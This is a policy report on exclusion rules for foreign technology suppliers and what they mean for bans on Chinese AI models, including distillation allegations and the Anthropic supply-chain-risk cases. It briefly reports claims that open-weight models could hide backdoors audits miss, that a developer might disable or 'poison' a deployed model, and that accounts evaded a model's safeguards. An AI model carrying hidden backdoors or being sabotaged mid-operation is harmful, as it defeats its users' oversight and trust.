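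On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules in a revised Cybersecurity Act. The Commission would designate countries that pose a cybersecurity risk and could then restrict suppliers based in, owned by or controlled from those countries. Control would include having executive managers there, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026). Mobile networks would have at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers' equipment from key parts. Fines could reach 7% of worldwide turnover (Clifford Chance, *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act*, 2026).

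The Parliament then cut the period to two years, while Spain wanted up to four (El Español, 2026, *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo*). In late November the member states reportedly dropped the power to designate countries (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Huawei would still face limits in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). If the change survives negotiations with the Parliament, officials would presumably have to justify restrictions for each supplier.

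| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Warning, 2012 | Inspection centre, 2010 | Recommended measures, 2020 |
| Time to remove | One year from first full funding, with extensions | Staged deadlines, 2023 to 2027 | Left to each country; 36 months proposed |
| Who pays | Federal government, for smaller carriers | Phone companies | Phone companies |
| Position in 2026 | 53 of 126 projects certified in June | 5G removal due by the end of 2027 | Binding rules under negotiation |

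### Who paid for the cost estimates

Estimates of what exclusion costs differ widely, and the highest came from organisations with an interest in keeping Huawei. In a 2019 study that Huawei paid for, Oxford Economics found that excluding a major supplier would raise the cost of building 5G by 8% to 29% in the countries it examined. The same year the GSMA, a phone companies' trade body that includes Huawei, estimated that a European ban on Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of building 5G and delay it by about 18 months. It attributed about half of the extra cost to higher prices from weaker competition.

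Strand Consult, a Danish firm that sells telecoms research, estimated that replacing Chinese equipment in European networks would cost only $3.5 billion. Its estimate excluded older equipment that phone companies would soon have replaced anyway and the price effect that made up much of the GSMA's figure. For the 2026 proposal, the European Commission estimated costs of €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for three years, or roughly €10 billion to €13 billion in total. Strand Consult's *Research Notes* finds this broadly consistent with the experience of countries that have already replaced such equipment, but the European Parliament's research service found several gaps in the Commission's analysis (Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*).

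*Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports a warning from the chief executives of 17 European phone companies that removal could drain the funds for 5G and 6G and disrupt service. Their companies would have to pay for the removal. The British government told Parliament in 2020 that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

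The American programme offers a check on all of these, because carriers had to submit invoices. Its approved estimates, nearly $5 billion for mostly small carriers, exceed Strand's early figure for the whole of Europe. Part of the gap arises because the FCC pays for labour, towers and disposal as well as equipment. Even so, an official who budgets for a ban should expect the first estimate to be too low, as Congress's was by a factor of more than two and a half.

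### Kaspersky: from federal computers to every customer

On 13 September 2017 DHS gave civilian agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan how to remove them and 90 days to start removing them. By November about 15% of the agencies that had reported had found some. Congress then banned the products across the federal government from October 2018, and Kaspersky lost its court challenge.

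DHS publicly explained that antivirus software can read every file on a computer and sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis. Russian law lets the intelligence services compel a company's help, and DHS was concerned about ties between Kaspersky officials and those services. In October 2017 newspapers reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. The US government never published its own evidence of this. Kaspersky acknowledged that in 2014 its software had flagged hacking tools on a home computer and, as part of ordinary antivirus work, copied an archive to Moscow that turned out to contain classified American material, but said it had deleted the archive.

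The wider ban came in June 2024, when the Commerce Department used powers created by a 2019 executive order to prohibit Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and most of its other security software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. People could keep using the software without penalty, but it would protect them less over time without updates.

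About a million American customers had to switch to other software. Kaspersky arranged for Pango, an American company, to take over its home users with a product called UltraAV. In September, many of them found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed UltraAV, in some cases with a VPN (a program that hides a user's internet traffic) they had not asked for. Kaspersky and Pango had emailed customers beforehand, but some said they never received a warning. The automatic switch avoided a gap in protection, but it used the same remote control over people's computers that had worried the Commerce Department.

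Kaspersky had tried to avoid the ban by opening itself to inspection. Under its Global Transparency Initiative, begun in October 2017, it moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland, let governments and large clients read its source code and updates at dedicated centres, and paid outside auditors to check its procedures. It also proposed letting an independent party verify the security of its products. The Commerce Department decided that only a total prohibition would remove the risk. One difficulty was that antivirus software changes several times a day, so a reviewer who approved one version would know little about the next.

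### Parts inside other companies' products

An exclusion is easy to evade if it covers only products that carry the supplier's name. Kaspersky licensed its virus scanner to other security companies, who sold it under their own brands. The 2017 DHS directive did not cover this embedded code. The law Congress passed three months later covered anything "developed or provided, in whole or in part" by Kaspersky, and the Commerce Department's ban covered integration into other products.

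For Huawei and ZTE, Section 889 applies where their equipment is a "substantial or essential component" of a system, or critical technology within it. It exempts equipment that can neither route users' traffic nor give access to its contents. The British direction is broader. It covers any network item with hardware, software or firmware parts that Huawei designed or made, except consumer devices and parts that play no role in processing data. In July 2026 the FCC announced plans to extend its own list from finished products to the parts inside them (Law360's *FCC Wants To Extend Covered List's Reach To Components*).

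If each measure had named Moonshot, the results for Cursor's Composer 2 would have differed:

| Wording | Would it cover Composer 2? |
|---|---|
| Supplier's branded products only (DHS, 2017) | No |
| Developed "in whole or in part" by the supplier (Congress, 2017) | Probably |
| "Substantial or essential component" (Section 889) | Arguable, because Composer 2 runs without the original Kimi |
| Any item with parts the supplier designed (Britain, 2022) | Arguable, because Cursor's training changed the weights |
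| Integration or licensing of the supplier's software (Commerce, 2024) | A licensing deal, probably; a free download, unclear |

Drafters of these measures were thinking of parts that stay recognisable inside a larger product, such as a Huawei chip in another company's router. A base model does not stay separate after further training, so a provenance rule cannot simply borrow the term "component" from telecoms law.

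### Equipment, updated software and weights

The suppliers' products also differ in how much they depend on their makers after the sale:

| | Phone-network equipment | Antivirus software | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How officials find it | Asset records and site visits | A scan of each computer | Sellers' records or comparison of weights |
| What it needs from its maker | Patches, spare parts and support | Frequent updates | Nothing |
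| Effect of cutting off the maker | Equipment becomes less secure over years | Protection decays within days or weeks | Existing copies keep working |
| How users replace it | Crews, towers and permits | Uninstall and install another | Load another model and test again |

The Commerce Department could make Kaspersky's software nearly useless by stopping its updates. The same approach would work against DeepSeek's app but not against downloaded copies of its model weights. Officials worried most that Kaspersky had a permanent channel through which it could change its product, and DeepSeek has no such channel to the downloaded copies.

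The carriers' troubles with weather, labour and permits are further evidence that a model is easier to replace than a radio. Finding every copy of a model may still be hard, since the Utah provider could not account for even physical equipment that it could have labelled.

### Lessons for model rules

Inspection may work better on weights than it did on Kaspersky. A weights file doesn't change unless somebody changes it, so a buyer can compare hashes to confirm that it has the version the testers examined. Britain's inspectors had to rebuild Huawei's programs to make the same check. They could read the source code, however, and nobody can yet understand a model's weights that well. Every fine-tuned copy of Qwen is also a separate model to test, much like the five versions of one base station.

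DHS asked agencies to list their Kaspersky products before it asked for their removal, and Britain stopped new installations of Huawei equipment years before the final deadline. A government could follow a similar order for AI models, first requiring agencies to list the models they use, then stopping new purchases for the most sensitive systems and giving lower-risk uses more time. It can also publish the reason for each deadline while withholding a list of secret sites, as Britain did.

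Any order that forces small companies to replace models should come with a tested estimate of the cost, and funding if the government expects them to act quickly. Replacing a model would cost far less than replacing phone masts, but a start-up that has to retest its whole product may have no more cash to spare than a rural carrier.

Customers should also choose the replacement themselves. If a banned chatbot company could transfer its users and their stored conversations to a successor it chose, the ban would move private data to another company without the users' consent, and the successor would gain customers without competing for them. Officials could prevent this by requiring the banned company to let customers export their data and by forbidding transfers without their consent.

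## Who gains when a supplier is excluded

An exclusion order sends the banned company's customers to its competitors, and critics suspect that this is often the purpose. In AI, their argument starts with price. In July 2026 the five most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many developers, were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the leading closed models, would be the obvious alternatives if those models were no longer available.

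On 22 July, 179 American start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association asked the Trump administration not to cut them off from foreign models. In their letter, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, they wrote that doing so would "entrench incumbents, and function as a tax on intelligence". David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, called the closed labs a duopoly that wanted the government to eliminate its open-source competition. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) also cites an unnamed source who said leading labs or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

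The critics also have a point about free products. At the illustrative prices of 50 cents per million tokens for an open model and $5 for a proprietary one, a company that spends $100,000 a year on the open model would pay $1 million to do the same work on the proprietary one. If a ban led the company to move a fifth of the work and drop the rest, the proprietary developer would gain $200,000, twice what the company had spent on the open model. Alibaba would lose no revenue from a customer like Airbnb, because Airbnb pays it nothing. The ban would hurt users and the American firms that host the models.

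Security officials reply that a warning can be true even when a rival profits from it. If a rival's profit were enough to discredit a warning, governments could never act on one. Users of cheap models also have a financial interest. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office warned that Chinese open-weight models might contain backdoors that audits would miss, and said that American companies should not jeopardise security for higher profits.

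### Four signs of capture

Since profit proves little, the useful evidence is whatever would be more likely if a rival had shaped the rule than if officials had reached it on their own. Four signs meet that standard:

- **Rivals supplied the evidence**, and nobody independent confirmed it.
- **The rule is wider than the stated risk**, so it removes products that do not pose the danger officials described.
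- **Equivalent domestic products escape it**, although they pose much the same danger.
- **The gains go to companies that lobbied for it**, and not merely to whoever was next in the market.

None of these signs is conclusive. If, for example, each sign appeared in 80% of captured rules and 40% of the rest, one sign would double the odds of capture, and four independent signs would multiply them by 16, raising an even chance to 94%. In practice the signs overlap, because a company that lobbies also tends to supply evidence, so four together would raise the probability by less.

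### Huawei and Kaspersky

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, used the suspicions about its competitor Huawei. In 2012 The Washington Post reported that Cisco had given customers a sales presentation about Huawei and national security. Cisco had also sued Huawei in 2003 for copying its router software.

When phone companies stopped buying mobile network equipment from Huawei, the main winners were Nokia of Finland, Ericsson of Sweden and Samsung of South Korea. In Britain, BT chose Nokia and Ericsson to replace Huawei in 2020. The United States no longer had a large maker of cellular radio equipment, since Nokia had absorbed the network businesses of both Motorola and Lucent.

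In 2020 Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, pressed Sweden's trade minister to reverse the country's exclusion of Huawei and ZTE because he feared Chinese retaliation against Ericsson's large business in China. The following year Ericsson's share of a big Chinese 5G contract fell from about 11% to about 2%. A company that expects to lose more in China than it gains at home is unlikely to have engineered the rule. Cisco remains a more plausible candidate, but it did not make the radio equipment that rural American carriers had to replace.

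Kaspersky's rivals also exploited its troubles. In September 2017 the American antivirus company McAfee cited the FBI's warnings about Kaspersky in its advertising, and the retailer Office Depot let Kaspersky customers exchange their subscriptions for McAfee's. Both promotions came after officials had warned about the company, and newspapers traced the most damaging allegation to Israeli spies, not a competitor. When the Commerce Department banned sales to all US customers in 2024, Kaspersky itself chose Pango to take over its home users. American antivirus programs, which have the same deep access to a computer, stayed on sale. They did not raise the same concern for officials because their makers are not subject to Russian law.

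### Drones

DJI dominated the American drone market before the government restricted the company. According to Legis1, Representative Elise Stefanik claimed that 90% of first responders' drones are Chinese-made. DJI's best-known American competitor is Skydio, a California company that stopped selling consumer drones in 2023 to concentrate on military, police and infrastructure customers.

Skydio spent more than half a million dollars a year on lobbying in 2022 and 2023, according to PetaPixel's *Skydio CEO Denies Lobbying to Get DJI Drones Banned in the US* (2024). Its chief executive, Adam Bry, also testified in 2024 before the House Select Committee on China, one of the main centres of support for restricting DJI. Bry denies lobbying for those restrictions. In DroneDJ's *We had nothing to do with it* (2024), he says the company mainly seeks support for agencies moving to American or allied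 drones. DroneXL (2024), a critic of the company, quotes him saying that its lobbyists work on "budgets for our customers to build and scale programs". Helping agencies switch is hard to separate from funding Skydio's customers, because a police force that receives money to replace its DJI drones may spend it with Skydio.

A later filing shows lobbying on the ban itself. In December 2025 the FCC added new foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, which already included Huawei and Kaspersky. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed on 20 July includes that addition among the subjects lobbyists raised with Congress, the Defense Department and the White House. The client appears to be Skydio, since the lobbyists match those listed for the company in Congress.wiki's *Skydio, Inc*.

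American law requires lobbyists to disclose the subjects they lobby on but not the positions they take, so the disclosures don't show whether Skydio wanted the listing kept, widened, or softened for the foreign parts it has depended on. In 2024 the Chinese government sanctioned the company, which lost its main battery supplier and had to ration batteries. The episode also supports the security officials' case, because it shows Beijing using the supply of components as a weapon.

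Others lobbied as well. An April 2026 filing in the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, lists tariffs on Chinese drones. Legis1 names Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, among several other American companies that lobby on drones. DJI lobbied in its own defense. It and the Chinese internet company Tencent together spent just over $1.1 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chinese military companies have already spent over $1 million lobbying Congress*.

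The scope of the December rule is the strongest sign that it protects domestic manufacturers. Officials had spent years describing a Chinese threat, yet the FCC listed new drones from every foreign country, including allies, and only later exempted some models that the Pentagon had cleared. Hobbyists lost access to new DJI models even though Skydio offered them no replacement. The evidence that the rule raised Skydio's income is weaker. Legis1 reports that Skydio won Air Force contracts in November 2025, before the FCC acted, and Congress had barred federal agencies from buying Chinese drones two years earlier.

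### Home routers

The dispute over routers has reached court. TP-Link began in China but now has its headquarters in California and says it is an American company. Krebs on Security (2025) calls low prices a big reason its routers are popular with households and small businesses. In 2024 TP-Link paid Netgear, an American competitor, $135 million to end years of patent litigation.

TP-Link sued Netgear in November 2025, while the Commerce Department was considering a ban on TP-Link's products. It alleged that Netgear had planted false claims of Chinese infiltration with journalists and internet influencers, which could cost TP-Link more than $1 billion in sales (Bloomberg Law's *Netgear Accused by Rival of China Smear to Fan Security Fear* (2025)). TP-Link also accuses Netgear of misrepresenting a Microsoft report on hacking (TechRadar's *The router wars are heating up*). Netgear denies running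 a smear campaign, and the court has dismissed the parts of the case that rested on other people's statements.

Netgear countersued TP-Link on 11 June 2026, one day after the Pentagon added TP-Link Technologies, the Chinese company from which TP-Link says it has separated, to its list of Chinese military companies. Netgear alleges that the claim of separation is false advertising. According to Tom's Hardware's *Netgear countersues TP-Link*, Netgear also alleges that TP-Link had more than 13,000 employees in China through 2024, against about 350 in the United States, and that 99.5% of the components in its American routers came from China. TP-Link says that no foreign government controls it and that it makes its products in Vietnam.

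The companies disagree about how much of the market TP-Link holds. Netgear puts TP-Link's share of American retail router sales at about 65%, while TP-Link puts its share of North American home Wi-Fi routers below 10%. Both could be roughly right, because many households get a router from their internet provider. If retailers sold only 15% of home routers, 65% of retail sales would be just under 10% of all home routers.

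Officials also have evidence of their own. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation in October 2025 and later sued the router maker TP-Link, saying that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its products in attacks on the United States (TechSpot). But the Justice Department said in January 2024 that most routers in one Chinese hacking network were old models from the American brands Cisco and Netgear that no longer received security updates. Any neglected router therefore carries the stated risk, though a Chinese-controlled maker could add to it by hiding a flaw or delaying a fix.

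In 2026 the FCC barred imports of routers built outside the United States, not just TP-Link's. The rule could also hurt Netgear, whose manufacturers are in Asia. Who gains will depend on the exceptions, as it did with drones.

| Case | Rivals supplied the evidence | Rule wider than the risk | Domestic equivalents escape | Gains went to those who lobbied | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | In part (Cisco) | Arguable | Few existed in mobile networks | Mostly no | Shared interest |
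| Kaspersky | Little sign of it | Arguable for home users | Same access, different government | No evidence | Shared interest |
| Drones | In part (testimony) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Strongest signs of capture, not proof |
| Routers | Disputed in court | Yes | Depends on exceptions | Not yet clear | Unresolved |

### What AI companies have asked for

OpenAI made the clearest early request for an origin rule on models. In its March 2025 submission to the White House consultation on an AI action plan, it called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". It proposed a ban, in the countries the United States trusted most, on Chinese-made models that endangered privacy and security. Anthropic's submission to the same consultation asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for the government to test powerful models, both domestic and foreign. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered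 most questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was plain.

OpenAI and Anthropic both became more vocal when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive's warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic again urged tighter export controls, saying that unauthorised distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap.

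In public, however, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic endorsed a ban. OpenAI signed the letter of 24 July defending open weights, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that barring American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers. He added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He asked instead for chip controls, action against distillation and stronger safety tests for every model, open or closed.

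Reports of private lobbying contradict these statements. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. Like the Axios account, the Times report is serious but relies on sources the public cannot question.

Lobbying records don't show whether US AI companies are trying to exclude Chinese competitors. Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI reported $1 million, up from $560,000 (AI Directory). Their lobbying included national security, export controls and government purchases of AI, which all matter to them for reasons besides Chinese competition. The two companies also disagree on regulation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic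 unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without that requirement.

### The distillation accusations

Officials depend most on companies in distillation cases. The developer of a closed model holds the records of who queried it, how often and from which accounts, so only the developer can start a case. In an April 2025 report, now on GovInfo, the House Select Committee called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and quoted OpenAI's account of DeepSeek employees evading its safeguards.

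In February 2026, Anthropic published more detail, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might easily send, so volume alone would not show copying. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, account details and patterns in the requests, but it did not publish the underlying logs, which outsiders would need to check the attribution.

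Two months later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to steal American models, in a memo described in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026). Anthropic had used the same phrase in February. The repetition suggests officials relied on the companies' account, although they may also have had their own intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information on such attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft (Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*), so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

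Not all distillation is wrongful. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so distilling their models for that purpose can be a breach of contract. Creating false accounts to do it strengthens the case against the distiller. But the same terms bind American start-ups, and a government that treated every breach as theft would be enforcing the incumbents' commercial terms for them. The letter published by Microsoft warns against confusing ordinary distillation with misappropriation and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address unlawful extraction.

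Companies can also defend themselves without an exclusion order. In October 2026, Anthropic stopped letting users alter the history of a conversation, which limits one way of extracting the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

### Interests on the other side

Opponents of a ban have as much money at stake, including companies other than the chip and cloud firms behind the July letter. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Replit, a coding service, buys models instead of making them. Replit's AI chief told her that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Several other signers had a more direct interest. Fireworks AI hosted the Kimi model behind Composer 2, DoorDash was under investigation for using Chinese models, and SpaceX bought Cursor the month after the letter.

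This kind of self-interest less easily explains why CrowdStrike signed a letter against restricting open weights. The security company had published the tests linking weak code from DeepSeek to political phrases, and its signature makes it less likely that those tests were an attempt to get the models banned.

Investors follow the same pattern. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* argues that the model is the product for a few frontier labs and a cost or building block for everyone else. This is a fair description of the industry, including the start-ups that venture capital firms invest in. Y Combinator, another investor in start-ups, signed the Little Tech letter. Its chief executive, Garry Tan, said he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggested an "American distillation regime", according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill'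 Frontier Models Too?* (2026). American start-ups would then get cheaper models at the expense of the companies that paid to develop them.

### Research on capture in AI policy

Research on companies' influence over AI policy predates the dispute over Chinese models. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing the agenda, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

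That finding counts against both camps. A closed lab may want a rule that removes a cheaper rival, while a chip company or an app developer may want no rule at all, and either could harm the public by getting its way. The study collected expert opinions and did not trace any particular rule to a lobbyist, so it shows which channels of influence to examine but not how often they work. More recently, Artzi (2026) argued in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate about open models and hidden its real difficulties. His essay is commentary and does not measure anyone's influence, but the list of signers gives his argument some support.

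### Capture or shared interest in AI

The four signs are mixed for AI. Rivals supplied much of the evidence on distillation. Frontier developers also advised the House inquiry, although the chairmen's foreword does not name them. The House Homeland Security Committee then recommended a set of measures to punish illicit extraction, which those developers would want. But the committees also questioned companies that use Chinese models, and government testers at CAISI confirmed the hacking ability that Anthropic reported in Zhipu's model.

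DHS's DeepSeek order covers more than its stated reasons justify, but those reasons don't include distillation, the labs' main complaint, so there is little to connect the order to that complaint.

American models have faced government controls too. Forlini reports that the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026 on security grounds, and that OpenAI had to work closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. An origin rule would still treat a Chinese model worse than an American open model with the same faults. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes to avoid this by making every model's market access depend on the same tests.

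So far, the closed labs have not received the benefit their critics feared. Axios reports that officials wary of stifling innovation killed several earlier proposals, including trade blacklisting and a rule making American hosts liable for security breaches. In July 2026 the White House again considered sanctions and trade bans, then backed off after pushback from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any open-weight developer over distillation, Zhou notes. The evidence shows a strong shared interest and heavy reliance on rivals' information, but not that rivals have captured any rule.

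Specific records could change these readings:

- **Drones:** what Skydio and AUVSI asked officials to do about the Covered List, with dates and any draft wording, and the evidence on which the FCC included drones from allied countries.
- **Routers:** Netgear's messages to journalists and officials, which the Delaware case may bring out, and the FCC's reasons for each exception it grants.
- **Private lobbying on AI:** notes of the meetings at which, according to Axios' source, labs or their allies proposed bans. If the notes showed OpenAI or Anthropic asking for a ban that they opposed in public, the case for attempted capture would be strong.
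- **Distillation:** the query logs and the evidence linking each account to a Chinese developer, examined by a laboratory that none of the companies pays.
- **The House inquiry:** the names of the frontier developers it consulted, the tests they supplied, and which recommendations they had proposed.

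## How far courts and procedures have restrained exclusion powers

A company that thinks officials have excluded it on weak evidence, or at a rival's urging, can ask a court to examine their reasons. In 2026 two American courts did this in cases brought by Anthropic, on nearly the same facts, and disagreed. Anthropic had fallen out with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) over the terms of a contract. The cases directly test whether notice, written reasons and judicial review keep officials from excluding the wrong companies.

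### The safeguards in FASCSA

FASCSA, the law behind the DeepSeek order, lets officials exclude a source that presents a "supply chain risk". The law defines this as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to spy on, deny, disrupt or manipulate its use. The definition does not mention the supplier's country.

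Under the law, the federal council can recommend an order that covers many agencies, as it did with DeepSeek, or the head of a single agency can exclude a source from that agency's own purchases under section 4713. Either way, officials must notify the company of the recommendation, share the information behind it as far as national security permits, and give the company 30 days to reply. They must also consider less intrusive measures and explain why these are not reasonably available. Under section 4713, an agency head who finds an urgent national security need can act first and give notice afterwards.

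An excluded company has 60 days to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit), the only court that can hear the case. The judges ask whether the decision was arbitrary, exceeded the law, broke the required procedure or lacked substantial support in the record. They may read classified evidence that the company never sees, so a company can lose without learning the main reason.

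Only the source that officials name has a right to notice and reply. A contractor that had built its product on DeepSeek's weights had no such right, and it got no early warning either because DHS published the order late.

The first order under the law was no more informative. In September 2025 the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, from the intelligence agencies' purchases. Contractors could find the order on a government procurement website, which they must check at least every three months. The government did not publish its evidence or explain why a narrower measure, such as keeping all backups on American servers, would not have been enough. The exclusion may have been well founded, but Acronis's other customers had no way to judge whether the danger applied to them too.

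### A contract dispute becomes a security designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

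In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law.

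On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply goods the country needs. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

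On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different law:

| | Section 3252 (enacted 2011) | FASCSA, section 4713 (enacted 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "otherwise subvert" | The same first two, extract data, "otherwise manipulate" |
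| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Notice to the company beforehand | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Yes, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed the company's red lines. He complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports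 identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use.

Thayer (2026), a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the government, makes a stronger version of the government's case that does not depend on hostility. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool the military relies on. That is a good reason to buy a different tool, but the legal question was whether it also justified a national security designation.

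### The San Francisco judgment

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not such an act. She also found that the Pentagon had shown no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

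Michael's main technical claim, about remote access, also failed. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model running on Pentagon systems. To update Claude, the Pentagon has to replace the model with a new one that it and its cloud providers have tested. The government's lawyers dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could hide something in an update, and that Anthropic differed from them because it had questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public.

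The Pentagon had also failed to follow the required procedure. Hegseth had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed a statement making that determination, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternatives. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael supplied it instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The day after the designation, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

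Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it the required notice. She also set aside the order that military suppliers stop all dealings with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no legal basis. Her judgment left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

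The lawsuit also forced the government to say how far its ban reached. In March its lawyers told Lin that a contractor could keep using Claude in its other business and could use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026). Contractors have no comparable answer about the DeepSeek order, which covers products "developed using" DeepSeek's models.

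The free-speech holding was the most contestable part of Lin's ruling. In March, the law professor Rozenshtein warned in *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case* (2026) that the government probably had the stronger case on this claim. He had filed a brief arguing that the supply-chain laws did not fit the dispute. Anthropic had publicly stated its views on AI safety for years while agencies bought its products, and the government acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" term.

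### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252 but held that FASCSA's definition is broader.

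The ruling depended largely on the meanings of two verbs. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. On these meanings, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model, and denies a function whenever it rules out a use. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

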